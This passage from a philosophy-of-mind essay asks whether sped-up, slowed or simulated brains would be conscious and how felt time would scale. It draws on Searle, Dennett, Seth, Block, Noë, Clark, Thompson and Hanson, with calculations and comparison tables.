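Suppose instead that only the biology speeds up, by a factor of 1,000. The average collapse still takes 25 milliseconds, but each gamma cycle lasts 25 microseconds. If every cycle starts a new superposition, each superposition has about a 0.1% chance of collapsing by itself before the cycle ends. At 40,000 cycles per second, the brain would have about 40 conscious moments per clock second, which is close to the normal rate. The person would think 1,000 times faster, but only about one cycle in a thousand would produce a conscious moment. For conscious moments to keep pace with thought,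 the brain would have to put 1,000 times as much tubulin into each superposition. By the proportional rule, that means about 20 million neurons instead of 20,000, and each moment would be 1,000 times as intense.

The beat version would need no extra tubulin if the microtubules' vibrations sped up with everything else, because the gap between the two frequencies would also become 1,000 times larger. Hameroff and Penrose don't discuss accelerated brains, so these results are inferences from their formulas.

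## Would a simulated brain be conscious if it ran at the right speed?

Orch OR rules out human-like experience in an ordinary computer because the computer lacks one particular quantum process. The philosopher John Searle made a more general argument, which he applied to every program on every machine. Some of his critics replied that the machine in his famous example seems mindless only because it is extremely slow. Others said that a machine that slow would in fact have no mind.

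### The room and the water pipes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door, and he follows the rules to work out which symbols to push back. His answers are so good that the people outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it also just manipulates symbols by their shapes and has nothing that he lacks.

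Searle's argument was originally about understanding. He later extended it to consciousness, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the 1980 version doesn't directly support that extension. Someone could think that a program understands Chinese without having any experience.

Some critics told Searle that he had picked the wrong kind of program. They proposed replacing the rules about Chinese with a model of a Chinese speaker's brain that reproduces the firing of every neuron as she hears a question and answers it. The fast and slow simulations run this program. In reply, Searle imagined the man in the room operating a system of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse in the speaker's brain. The man follows a rulebook for opening and closing the valves until an answer comes out at the far end. Searle thinks that neither the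 man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of the neurons' firing but lack the brain's causal powers, by which he means whatever enables a brain to produce mental states.

A natural answer is that the whole system understands, even though the man, who is only one part of it, doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand. It is hard to imagine him memorising the pipes in the same way, since a human brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses. The philosopher David Cole also reversed the thought experiment by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that they were jointly producing someone who understood English.

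### Rain and arithmetic

Searle's main point is that simulating something is different from duplicating it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) cites his remark that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. The program reproduces the structure of the storm but contains no water. Searle regarded the brain as a kind of machine, and allowed that an artificial machine could also think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's.

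One commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply, and that you can play a real game on a simulated Atari. Simulating a computation carries out that computation. Searle's opponents think experience is like arithmetic in this respect, while Searle thinks it is like rain, which a simulation does not produce. These examples illustrate the two views but give no independent reason to choose between them.

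Speed makes no difference in either comparison. A weather simulation leaves the room dry however fast it runs, so if experience is like rain, neither the fast nor the slow simulation has any. A sum done slowly is still a sum, so if experience is like arithmetic, both simulations have it. Speed could matter only if experience were more like control. A simulated thermostat wired to a real boiler can keep a house warm, but it must respond before the house gets cold.

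Douglas Hofstadter also objected that a simulated storm might feel wet to simulated people. The neuroscientist Anil Seth replies in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because simulated people can feel wet only if computation is enough for experience. Seth is correct, but Hofstadter's point still has some force, because we can't tell whether anyone inside the computer feels wet from the fact that nobody outside it gets wet.

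### Too slow to recognise

In 1990 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in *Scientific American* with a parody. Physicists say that light consists of electromagnetic waves, so a sceptic tests this by waving a magnet in a dark room. The room stays dark, and the sceptic concludes that the physicists are wrong. In fact the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low, and they are too weak, for anyone to see them. A magnet waved three times per second produces waves of 3 hertz, while green light has a frequency of about 550 trillion hertz. Steven Pinker used the same example in *How the Mind Works* (1997). He argued that Searle had slowed the computation down so much that people no longer recognise it as understanding, because the understanding they are used to is fast.

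In 1987 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. If the man with the water pipes turned one valve per second, and each turn counted as one operation, he would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of brain activity. On the step-count formula, k is then 10^-15, and a year of work produces about 32 nanoseconds of felt time. Someone who watched him for a lifetime would see less than 3 microseconds of the speaker's mental life, so it is not surprising that they would see no sign of understanding.

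This version of the speed reply fits the step-count view well. On that view, the pipes would produce the same experience as a fast computer, but over far more clock time, and the reply explains why this is hard to believe. But it shows only that intuitions about very slow systems are unreliable, and gives no reason to think that the pipes understand. The Churchlands' example could even suggest that speed matters, since a 3-hertz wave is never visible, however long one waits. But physicists regard slow and fast waves as the same kind of thing, which was the point of the parody.

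Searle replied in the same issue that the comparison fails. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects at any frequency, whereas symbols, considered only as symbols, have no effect except to trigger the next step of the program. Running the program faster therefore adds nothing that could produce a mind. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks speed alone turns symbol manipulation into understanding. But Pinker and the Churchlands were only explaining why people misjudge the slow case, which doesn't require speed to add anything.

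In their 1981 book *The Mind's I*, Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a thought experiment like Searle's has several adjustable settings: the simulation's material, level of detail and size, and the size and speed of the worker inside it. Searle chose paper, coarse detail, a room, a human being and a slow pace. Other choices lead to other intuitions. John Haugeland imagined a Chinese woman whose neurons can no longer stimulate one another. A tiny, extremely fast demon sees which neurons fire and stimulates the ones they would have stimulated, so she goes on talking as before. Searle agreed that she would still understand Chinese, because her neurons keep their causal powers and the demon only helps them.

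For Searle, then, the material matters, not the worker's size or speed. Hofstadter and Dennett think the cases between the woman and the room form a continuous series, which makes it hard to say where understanding stops. But speed would matter to the woman, because if the demon worked 1,000 times too slowly, the chemistry inside her neurons would continue at its normal pace and her brain activity would break down. The same mismatch arises in the governor when its engine speeds up while gravity stays the same.

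Enlarging a brain would also slow it down if its signals still travelled at the same speed. In the early eighteenth century, Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around in it as if in a mill, and argued that the visitor would find only parts pushing one another. If a brain were enlarged 100,000 times, a cell body 20 micrometres across would become 2 metres wide, and the brain would be 17 kilometres long. Signals travelling at 10 metres per second would take 28 minutes to cross it, compared with 17 milliseconds in a normal brain, so Leibniz's visitor would be watching a mind that ran far more slowly than normal.

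### Too slow to have a mind

In *Fast Thinking* (1987), Dennett argued that speed is part of what it takes to have a mind. An animal that can't work out what is happening around it in time to act is not intelligent in practice, however complicated its brain. He stressed that only relative speed matters. If the events that mattered to a creature happened 100 times more slowly, its brain could slow down by the same factor without any loss.

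Dennett used the need for speed to explain why the material of a brain might matter after all. A computer that does one thing at a time can in principle compute anything that any other computer can, but it may be far too slow to guide a body. Brains avoid this problem by doing huge numbers of things at once. Dennett also speculated that each neuron might use its enzymes as tiny computing elements. A chip that simulated the neuron would then fall behind, because it would have to keep up with individual molecules, which are smaller and faster than its own components. He admitted that this was unlikely, since some neuroscientists think a neuron cannot pass on the results of such fast reactions in time. But he was prepared to bet that anything as quick-witted as the robot C-3PO from *Star Wars* would have a living brain controlling it.

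Supercomputers have since passed 10^18 operations per second, which is 1,000 times Sejnowski's figure for the brain. Dennett's bet now depends mostly on his speculation about enzymes. His argument about minds concerns any two machines that run at different speeds, so it doesn't depend on that speculation.

Dennett imagined two physical systems running the same program, one of them a million times slower than the other. What the fast one does in a second takes the slow one more than 11 days, so only the fast one can steer a body through the world. Dennett thought we may therefore call the fast one a mind but not the slow one. He added that slowing down the outside world would have the same effect as speeding up the machine, "if that made sense", which it does in a virtual world.

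Dennett's criterion conflicts with the step-count view. The two machines go through identical steps, so on the step-count view they have the same experiences, if any. On Dennett's criterion, connecting the slow machine to a slower world could give it a mind without changing its program or speed. In the four test cases, his criterion sets only a minimum speed. The accelerated brain, the fast simulation and the neuromorphic copy can all keep up with ordinary events, because a machine that is too fast can wait. The slow simulation has a mind in a slow virtual world but not if it has to control a robot on a street. These verdicts are inferences from Dennett's example.

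The speed criterion is more convincing for intelligence than for experience. Dennett wondered whether some people with Parkinson's disease are demented or just have brains that are terribly slow but otherwise normal. If a patient's brain is only slow, she may be unable to cope without help, but it would be strange to conclude that she feels nothing. Dennett left the question of consciousness to other work, so he may not have meant the criterion to cover her feelings. His idea was closer to Ritchie and Klein's, that a late answer can be a wrong one.

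Searle told Dennett that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant", meaning that a robot might act as quickly and cleverly as a person and still have no experience. Dennett objected that the causal powers Searle cared about would then have no detectable effect on the robot's behavior, so nobody could ever find out whether a machine has them. Searle said that whether silicon could produce a mind was an empirical question, but according to Dennett he never explained how to investigate it. More recent theorists have tried to fill this gap by naming the physical features they think matter.

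### Seth and the pace of living things

Seth has become the best-known defender of biological naturalism. The term comes from Searle, but Seth uses it for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His case begins with perception. He thinks the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and corrects its errors, and that people experience its current best guess. The brain also predicts what is happening inside the body, mainly to control it. When someone stands up, for example, their blood pressure has to rise or they will faint. Seth suggests that emotions and moods depend on such predictions, which is why they feel good or bad.

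Seth then extends this account of regulation to single cells. A neuron has to keep itself within safe limits and continually rebuild its own parts, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. Some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If a neuron's signals are tied to its metabolism in this way, it is hard to separate the brain's computation from the living matter that carries it out. Seth therefore doubts the assumption, made in thought experiments about gradual replacement, that silicon parts could replace neurons without changing what the brain does.

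In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay from January 2026, Seth makes a separate argument about time. Like the dynamicists, he objects that an algorithm fixes only the order of its steps, which could be "a microsecond or a million years" apart. He argues that living things exist in continuous time because they have to resist decay at every moment, and that experience also flows rather than jumping from one state to the next. He therefore thinks that describing the brain as an algorithm leaves out something important about both life and experience.

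Seth doesn't accept that a simulation would be conscious if it ran at the right speed, though this argument could suggest it. A computer that matched a living brain's timing exactly would still only be simulating it, and he thinks a simulation produces experience only if experience is a form of computation.

The need to resist decay also doesn't tie living things to one speed. A cell dies if its repairs stop while the damage continues, but in the accelerated brain, damage and repair both happen k times faster, so repair still keeps up. A human brain can even come close to pausing. During some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to about 18 °C and stop the blood flow for up to half an hour. The brain's electrical activity disappears, and the patient normally wakes up afterwards. With a Q10 of 2.5, the brain's chemistry runs at about a sixth of its normal speed at 18 °C. Damage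 slows along with repair, though not enough to allow an unlimited pause.

The body is a bigger problem for Seth's accelerated brain. If the brain ran 1,000 times faster in an ordinary body whose heart beat 72 times per minute, the heartbeats would be about 14 minutes apart on the brain's own timescale. Seth thinks emotions consist partly of predictions about the heart, so this person's emotions might be very strange. The brain would also need about 1,000 times its usual power, or some 20 kilowatts, which an ordinary bloodstream couldn't supply. Both problems go away if the whole body speeds up too.

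### Block's realisers and biological computation

Seth's argument concerns life as a whole, while the philosopher Ned Block focuses more narrowly on brain processes in a 2025 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. He distinguishes the computational role of a brain process, meaning what it does with its inputs and outputs, from its realiser, the biological mechanism that fills this role. For example, a neuron's role might be to add up signals, which it does using charged atoms and neurotransmitters. Most current theories of consciousness consider only roles, and Block thinks they overlook the possibility that experience needs particular realisers. *Exorcising the Ghost in the Machine* reports that his example is electrochemical processing, in which signals are partly electrical and partly chemical.

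An advanced computer program is a better candidate for experience than a simple animal if roles matter most, but the animal is the better candidate if realisers do, because its nervous system works by the same kind of chemistry as ours. Block's argument doesn't settle which matters more, but it shows that evidence from human beings can't easily settle it either, because in people the roles and the realisers always occur together.

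If experience needed chemical signals, there would be a limit to how fast an artificial brain could run. A neurotransmitter crosses the gap between two neurons by diffusion, which takes a time of roughly

t = x²/(2D)

where x is the width of the gap and D measures how quickly the molecule spreads. With typical values of 20 nanometres and 3 × 10^-10 square metres per second, t is about 0.7 microseconds. In an ordinary brain this is a tiny part of the delay at a synapse, which is around half a millisecond. In a copy 1,000 times faster, the whole delay would have to be half a microsecond, so the molecules would arrive too late even if everything else happened instantly. Engineers could narrow the gap, but they couldn't speed up the device indefinitely and keep the same chemistry. The accelerated brain avoids the limit only because, by definition, its molecules also spread faster.

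The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a view they call biological computationalism, which falls between Block's view and computational functionalism. In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, they suggest that researchers need to revise what counts as computation before they can usefully debate whether synthetic systems could be conscious. They think that the brain computes, but differently from a digital computer. Its computation is hybrid, with continuous changes, such as drifting voltages and chemical concentrations, and discrete events, such as spikes, constantly affecting each other. It also can't be split into levels the way a digital computer can be cleanly split into software and hardware, because activity in molecules, cells and whole networks is part of one process. They attribute this to the brain's need to save energy.

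*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes a related view from Dean Buonomano, who studies how brains tell time. He regards consciousness as a process that unfolds in continuous time. Pausing a digital computer doesn't affect its computation, and he takes this as a sign that it is a different kind of system from a brain. He leaves open the possibility that a machine with continuous dynamics could be conscious.

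The table applies these views to the four test cases. Its entries are inferences and cover only whether there would be any experience, since none of these theorists gives an account of felt duration.

| View | Physical feature that matters | Accelerated brain | Fast and slow simulation | Neuromorphic copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Causal powers equal to the brain's | Yes | No | Only if its parts have those powers |
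| Seth, if continuous dynamics and fine timing are enough | Continuous change in physical time | Yes | No | Possible |
| Seth, if life is necessary | Metabolism and self-production | Yes, if its supplies keep up | No | Only if the device is alive |
| Block, if the realiser is electrochemical | Electrical and chemical signalling | Yes | No | Not in silicon |
| Milinkovic and Aru | Hybrid computation across inseparable levels | Yes | No | Possible, with the right design |

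In every row, the result is the same for the fast and slow simulations. If any of these views is correct, a digital simulation has no experience at any speed.

### Why should these features matter?

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*, Eric Schwitzgebel complains that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property animals have that computers lack, or why that property matters. The table seems to weaken the first complaint, but the second applies to every row.

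A digital computer can only approximate continuous change. It stores numbers with limited precision, so its model of a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow quickly, will soon depart from the real system's path. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) accepts this but denies that it shows anything about consciousness. The model can still have the same long-run statistics as the original, much as a climate model can get the typical number of storms right without predicting any particular one. A real brain would also have taken a different path if a few molecules had moved differently, and nobody thinks the person would then have been unconscious. The argument doesn't prove that continuous change is irrelevant to consciousness, but it removes the main reason for thinking that a digital approximation must lose something essential.

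Continuous dynamics also aren't unique to living things. Johannes Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may exist outside biology. Analogue and neuromorphic chips already use voltages that change continuously and signals whose exact timing matters. If experience depends on those features, engineers could provide them without building anything alive. Seth largely accepts this. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains, and he rejects the idea that only carbon-based life could be conscious.

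The speed of a neuromorphic copy of a brain would be much harder to change than the speed of a program. Seth describes chips that Adrian Thompson designed by artificial evolution, some of which worked only at a certain room temperature. Thompson tried to overcome this by evolving them in fridges set at different temperatures. When a machine's behaviour depends on physical details like these, speeding up one part is likely to change what the whole machine does, as warming a brain changes what it does. A copy that ran k times faster would need a new design for each value of k.

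The commentary *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to Seth's use of predictive processing and the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how systems keep themselves in the states they need to survive. Watt's governor illustrates the problem. Seth, like van Gelder, uses it as an example of something that isn't a computer. It corrects errors continuously and in physical time but isn't conscious, so this kind of self-correction can't be enough for experience. Seth can answer that a governor doesn't build or repair itself, and that he is proposing a necessary condition, so an unconscious governor is no counterexample. But then his argument depends mostly on self-production, and it is less clear why a mind should need that. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, supports a biological view of consciousness but thinks Seth's reliance on predictive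 processing is probably a mistake.

As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, Seth thinks conscious digital AI is very unlikely if computational functionalism is false, whether or not life is necessary for consciousness. His verdict on simulations is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on life being necessary, but this leaves him with no positive reason to treat a simulated brain differently from a biological one, only doubts about computational functionalism.

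If the brain's activity is computation, as biological computationalism holds, the point about the simulated calculator seems to apply, and simulating that activity should count as doing it. Milinkovic and Aru can reply that a digital computer would be doing a different computation with similar results. A slide rule, for example, multiplies by adding lengths, while a program can give the same answers without using lengths. Whether the program does the same computation depends on whether the answers are enough or the method has to match, and Seth acknowledges that there is room for disagreement. For multiplication, people care only about the answer, so Milinkovic and Aru have to explain why experience depends on the method.

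Seth mentions one way to make progress, which is to use existing measures of causal closure. These show whether a system's large-scale behaviour depends only on its large-scale state or also on finer details. The design of a properly working computer guarantees closure, which is why the same software runs on different machines, but closure might fail in a brain. If the brain's large-scale activity proved to be closed, the case for separating mind from metabolism would be much stronger. If it did not, a simulation would have to include more detail, though this alone would not show that the simulation lacked experience.

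## Does an accelerated mind need an accelerated world?

Searle, Seth and Block look for the source of experience inside the brain or the living body. Other theorists think that perceiving is an interaction between an animal and its surroundings. A brain might run 1,000 times faster while arms, cups and other people move no faster than before. How much this matters depends partly on whether the body and the world are part of a person's experiences or only cause them.

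### Seeing as a skill

Nerve impulses from the eye are much like nerve impulses from the ear, so why does one lead to seeing and the other to hearing? O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster scrambles the control cable. The screens and dials no longer make sense, but by pulling each lever and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which signals come from the cameras and which from the robot arms. O'Regan and Noë think the brain must likewise rely on the rules that link movements to changes in sensation, which they call sensorimotor contingencies.

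Each sense has its own rules for how movement changes its input. The image on the retina shifts and distorts in a particular way when the eyes turn, goes blank when they close, and expands when a person walks forwards. Blinking does nothing to sounds, but moving the head towards a sound makes it louder, and turning the head changes the interval between its reaching one ear and the other. On this theory, people see when they explore the world with a practical grasp of the visual rules.

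As evidence for the theory, Noë cites devices that let blind people use touch in place of sight. A camera on the head controls a grid of small stimulators on the back or tongue. At first people feel only touches. Once they have moved the camera around and learned how the touches change, the experience becomes partly like vision, and they duck when a ball comes towards them. In *Spreading the Joy?* (2009), the philosopher Andy Clark objects that this evidence shows only that movement matters for training. Once training has changed the brain, the brain's activity might be enough for the experience.

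### A cup that takes seven minutes to fall

A cup dropped from height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the strength of gravity, so a one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds. On the step-count view, that fall would seem to last about seven and a half minutes to a mind running 1,000 times faster, and a 200-millisecond arm movement would seem to take 3 minutes and 20 seconds. In felt time, gravity would be weaker by a factor of k², where k is the speedup, so for this mind it would seem a million times weaker.

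Suppose that a woman's brain is accelerated in this way but the rest of her body is not, and she decides to catch the cup. The command travels about a metre to her hand at perhaps 50 metres per second, so about 20 felt seconds pass before her muscles receive it. She then has felt minutes to watch the arm move and correct its path. She would probably catch the cup, but she would have to send each command and wait to see its effect, much as engineers do with a rover on Mars.

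The rules that depend only on position would still hold. If she looks above a straight line, its image on her retina curves just as it would for anyone else, even if the eye movement seems to take her 50 seconds. The rules that involve time would change. Sound takes about 0.6 milliseconds to cross the width of a head, so a click from one side would seem to reach her far ear more than half a second after the near one, and she might hear two clicks instead of one click with a direction. If her retina sped up too, it would have only a thousandth of the usual time to collect light, so a sunny street would look about as dim as a hallway.

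Vision might also become less rich. The eye picks up fine detail and colour mainly at the centre of view, yet the whole scene seems detailed. According to Clark, Noë's explanation is that the rest of the room seems present because a flick of the eye could easily bring any part of it into focus. For the accelerated woman, a flick of the eye takes nearly a minute. If Noë is right, the edges of her room might no longer seem fully there. Neither O'Regan nor Noë discusses faster brains, so these effects are inferences.

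If her body sped up too but the world did not, her hand would cover half a metre in 0.2 milliseconds, averaging 2.5 kilometres per second, about seven times the speed of sound. Her muscles would have to produce a million times their usual force.

If the world speeds up as well, all these changes disappear. In a virtual world that runs 1,000 times faster, the cup lands after 0.45 milliseconds, which she experiences as 0.45 seconds, and the click reaches her two ears 0.6 microseconds apart. Every interval between a movement and its result shrinks by the same factor as the intervals in her brain, so the rules she learned as a child still apply. Similarly, Watt's governor traces the same path when all its parts and forces scale together. This is easy to arrange for a simulated person because one program can advance the brain and its surroundings in the same steps.

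### Getting used to a delay

If people can learn new timing rules, the accelerated woman might adapt to the ordinary world without needing a faster one. Cunningham, Billock and Tsou (2001), in *Sensorimotor Adaptation to Violations of Temporal Contiguity*, argue that the brain must be able to adjust to changes in timing because neural processing speed changes over a lifetime. In their experiment, people used a computer mouse to steer a virtual plane past obstacles, and the plane responded about 200 milliseconds late. They steered badly at first but improved with practice. When the experimenters removed the delay, their steering got worse again, which suggests they had adapted to the delay and not just become more careful. Some said the plane now seemed to move before the mouse did. A later attempt to repeat the experiment failed, although a different design did produce an aftereffect.

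In 2006 Stetson, who also led the free-fall study, tested this illusion with three colleagues. Participants pressed a key, saw a flash, and judged which had come first. The experimenters made most flashes come 100 milliseconds later than in a comparison condition. After participants adapted, flashes that came soon after the key press often seemed to come before it. The time at which a flash seemed simultaneous with the press shifted by about 44 milliseconds. Heron, Hanson and Whitaker (2009), in *Effect before Cause*, also found that removing a delay could make an event seem to precede the action that caused it. Their title describes the recalibration as "supramodal", meaning that it isn't confined to one sense.

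Sounds and flashes give a similar result. In one experiment, people adapted to sounds that came either 235 milliseconds before a flash or 235 milliseconds after it. These two lags are 470 milliseconds apart, but after 78 trials the points at which sound and flash seemed simultaneous differed by only 59 milliseconds. People therefore seem to adapt to only part of a change in timing, at least over short periods.

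The experiments show that the brain learns when to expect the results of its actions, and that this learning affects the order in which events seem to happen. Both findings fit the sensorimotor theory, but they don't show that the exchange between a person and the world is part of experience, because a brain that produced experience entirely by itself would also have to learn which sensations its own actions cause. The experiments also didn't measure how long anything seemed to last.

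They also don't show that anyone could adapt to a large speedup. Suppose that one action normally has its effect after 35 milliseconds and another after 200. Adding a delay of 100 milliseconds makes these 135 and 300, so the same correction works for both. A speedup of 1,000 makes them 35 and 200 felt seconds, and no single correction works for both. The accelerated woman would have plenty of felt time to practise, since 78 arm movements would take her more than four felt hours. But the narrow interval within which neurons must fire for a synapse to change strength would be 1,000 times shorter in her brain, so it might struggle to connect a command with a result that came felt minutes later.

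### Smaller bodies for faster minds

The economist Robin Hanson suggests changing the body instead. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". A typical em is a "kilo-em", which runs 1,000 times faster than a human. Hanson thinks the most natural body for an em shrinks in proportion to the em's speed, so a kilo-em's body would be about a millimetre tall.

Robin Hanson explains the reasoning on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Every movable body part has a natural period of vibration. For human limbs this is a fraction of a second, about the same as human reaction times. Reacting faster would sometimes help, but usually not enough to justify the resources it would take. Smaller parts have shorter periods, so a smaller body suits a faster brain.

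Hanson's rule shrinks lengths and times by the same factor, so speeds in metres per second stay the same. A robot 1.7 millimetres tall would walk at a human pace of 1.4 metres per second. It would cover more than 800 times its own height every clock second but, like a person, less than its own height every felt second. Gravity doesn't scale in the same way. A person falls their own height in about 0.6 seconds, while the robot would need about 19 felt seconds. Its weight would be a billion times smaller than a person's and its surface area only a million times smaller, so a breeze could carry it away. Hanson notes that gravity would seem weaker to a kilo-em and winds stronger.

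Living things don't follow his rule closely. From bacteria to large vertebrates, the simplest responses to a stimulus almost all take within a factor of ten of 25 milliseconds, although the organisms' masses differ by a factor of about 10^20. Animals can also cope in other ways when their nerves are slow for their bodies. According to *Not so fast* (2018), an article about research by Heather More, Donelan and their colleagues, small animals' bodies can probably recover from stepping in a hole without help from the nervous system, while large animals may rely more on predicting the results of their movements. A mind much faster than its body has the opposite problem, because it feels too much time pass between an action and its result.

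A smaller body would therefore restore only some of the timing rules. Hanson expects most ems to live and work in virtual reality, where programmers can restore all of them. Even there, the speed of light limits who can meet. Hanson calculates that kilo-ems have to be within 15 kilometres of one another for a natural conversation. Light covers the 30 kilometres there and back in 0.1 milliseconds, which feels like a tenth of a second to them. Ems that run at very different speeds could talk if the slower one moved temporarily to faster hardware.

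### Causing experience and being part of it

The argument so far assumes only that the body and the world affect what people experience, which hardly anyone denies. O'Regan and Noë's *What it is like to see* (2001) goes further, arguing that experience consists in the way brain processes enable a "give-and-take" between the perceiver and the environment, and that these processes do not generate it. Hanna's *Minding the Body* (2011) gives the name "Extended Conscious Mind Thesis" to the general claim that the mechanisms that make up experience include facts about the body and the outside world.

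Clark uses a television to explain the distinction. The incoming signal controls every detail of the picture, but the transmitter isn't part of what physically produces the picture on the screen. Similarly, wine rolling across the tongue might drive the brain through the states that produce its taste without being part of the experience. Clark thinks defenders of the extended view sometimes move too quickly from the claim that something drives an experience to the claim that it partly makes up the experience.

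He takes one of their arguments more seriously. Suppose that the taste of wine requires brain activity to change over time in a distinctive way, and that in nature only wine rolling over a tongue can produce that change. Then it is hard to say whether the wine is a cause of the experience or a part of it. Either way, the accelerated woman may be unable to taste wine normally. If she rolls it across her tongue for two seconds, that will feel to her like over half an hour, and her brain would probably not go through the usual changes. A world sped up to match her would fix this in either case.

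The distinction matters when the brain does the same thing without its usual surroundings. Block imagines a brain that comes together by chance in exactly the state of a normal brain, and he thinks it would have the same experience. On Noë's view, a momentary duplicate would have no experience, because experience is an activity that takes time, like a game or a dance. Clark suggests letting the chance event produce the whole sequence of brain states, which removes the objection about time but not the objection that the brain has no world around it.

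### The brain in a vat

Enactivism is the wider movement behind this debate. Gallagher's *Embodied and Enactive Approaches to Cognition* groups it with three related approaches, which treat the mind as embodied, embedded or extended. The philosopher Evan Thompson has developed a version that starts from life instead of perception. His *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* (2005) relates the mind to the body at three levels: the body's regulation of itself, its sensorimotor exchange with the world, and its interaction with other people. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another leading enactivist, adds that an organism must not only maintain itself but also notice when it is drifting towards danger and act before it gets there. Seth also connects experience with life, but enactivists give the exchange with the environment a larger role than he does.

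Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue for their view by asking what it would take to keep a brain working normally in a vat. The brain would need fluid to protect it and carry away waste, and a blood supply that responded at once to whichever region was active. Since the brain generates much of its own activity, no outside operator could work out its needs in advance, so it would have to help control its own life support. Signals to its optic nerve would have to change in step with its commands to move the eyes. Thompson and Cosmelli think the only practical solution is to give the brain real sensors and limbs that it can control, which would turn the vat into a substitute body.

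This is a convincing account of how much engineering the thought experiment leaves out, but a less convincing argument that the body is part of experience. Thompson and Cosmelli accept that experience might depend only on the state of the brain even if nobody could separate the brain from a body. They conclude that an *explanation* of consciousness has to include both. They reply to Block that a stomach outside a body isn't digesting even if it goes through all the usual states, and that a brain without a body likewise isn't experiencing anything. The comparison works only if experience involves something outside the brain, as digestion involves food, and Block denies that it does.

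Clark doesn't think the vat helps Block's side either. If a brain lost the region it uses to see motion and a vat supplied the missing signals, the brain would still see motion, but nobody would conclude that the region plays no part in normal motion vision. Similarly, a vat that does everything a body does can't show that bodies are unnecessary.

An accelerated brain in a vat would also need a fast vat. An ordinary circulation takes a second or two to send more blood to a busy region, which is equivalent to roughly half an hour for neurons running 1,000 times faster. The vat would have to respond 1,000 times sooner, so if Thompson and Cosmelli are right that a working vat would amount to a body, the brain would need an accelerated body of some kind.

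### Is the body too slow to be part of experience?

Clark's main argument against extended experience is about timing, and is based partly on a suggestion by Eliasmith. Because bodies have mass, they respond poorly to fast signals. They act as a low-pass filter, like a wall that lets through the bass from the stereo next door but blocks the treble. Experience may require groups of neurons in different parts of the brain to synchronise to within a millisecond. If so, only processes inside the brain and nervous system are fast enough to take part, and the rest of the body and the world can only drive them. Clark doesn't apply this argument to ordinary thinking, where he allows that slow gestures may be part of a person's reasoning.

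Thompson and Cosmelli answer that light passes through the eye's lens in a tiny fraction of the time the brain needs to coordinate its response, so the body isn't a slow filter. This is true of incoming light, but Clark's argument also concerns outgoing movements, which are slowed by the mass of the eyes and arms. Their better reply is that fast brain processes could be necessary for perception without being sufficient for it, since a process can have both fast and slow parts. Clark would need to show that every part of an experience has to take part in the fast synchrony, and the evidence that synchrony matters at all is mixed.

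They also object that Clark explains why particular experiences come and go, but not why a creature is conscious at all. Being awake is a background state that changes slowly and depends on brain regions closely involved in regulating the body. This is a fair point about the scope of his argument, though a slow state could still depend on the brain alone.

Clark limits his conclusion to "standard human agents circa 2009", because a fast enough link between brains and machines might extend the physical basis of experience. His argument depends on how fast the body is compared with the brain. This implies that the boundary of a mind could depend on the world it lives in, though Clark doesn't say so. In the accelerated woman's brain, synchrony is precise to within a microsecond instead of a millisecond, while her arms are as slow as before, so the case for keeping experience inside her head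 is stronger. But a simulated brain could exchange information with a virtual body at every step of the program. Nothing would filter the signals, so Clark's argument would give no reason to exclude the virtual body from the mind.

### The four cases in two worlds

The two positions differ on felt time. If the world only causes experience, the accelerated woman has 1,000 times as much experience per hour in either world, though much of it would be dull or strange in the ordinary one. If perceiving is an exchange with the world, the speed of the exchange matters too. People move their eyes about three times per second, or roughly 11,000 times an hour. With a faster brain but ordinary eye muscles, she couldn't move her eyes much more often, so her perceptual life might be hardly any longer than anyone else's. In a matching world, she would make 11 million eye movements an hour. Her private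 thoughts could speed up in either world, because the sensorimotor theory is about perception.

The table gives the verdicts of the two theories that make the exchange part of experience. All of them are inferences.

| Case | Sensorimotor theory, ordinary world | Sensorimotor theory, matching world | Thompson and Cosmelli's enactivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated brain | Distorted perception, unless it can learn new rules | Normal perception, k times faster | Conscious if its body keeps up |
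| Fast simulation | The same, if a simulated skill counts as a skill | Normal perception, k times faster, on the same condition | No experience with only a virtual body |
| Slow simulation | Can perceive only very slow changes | Normal perception, more slowly, on the same condition | No experience with only a virtual body |
| Neuromorphic copy | Distorted perception, unless it can learn new rules | Normal perception, k times faster | Possible in a robot that maintains itself |

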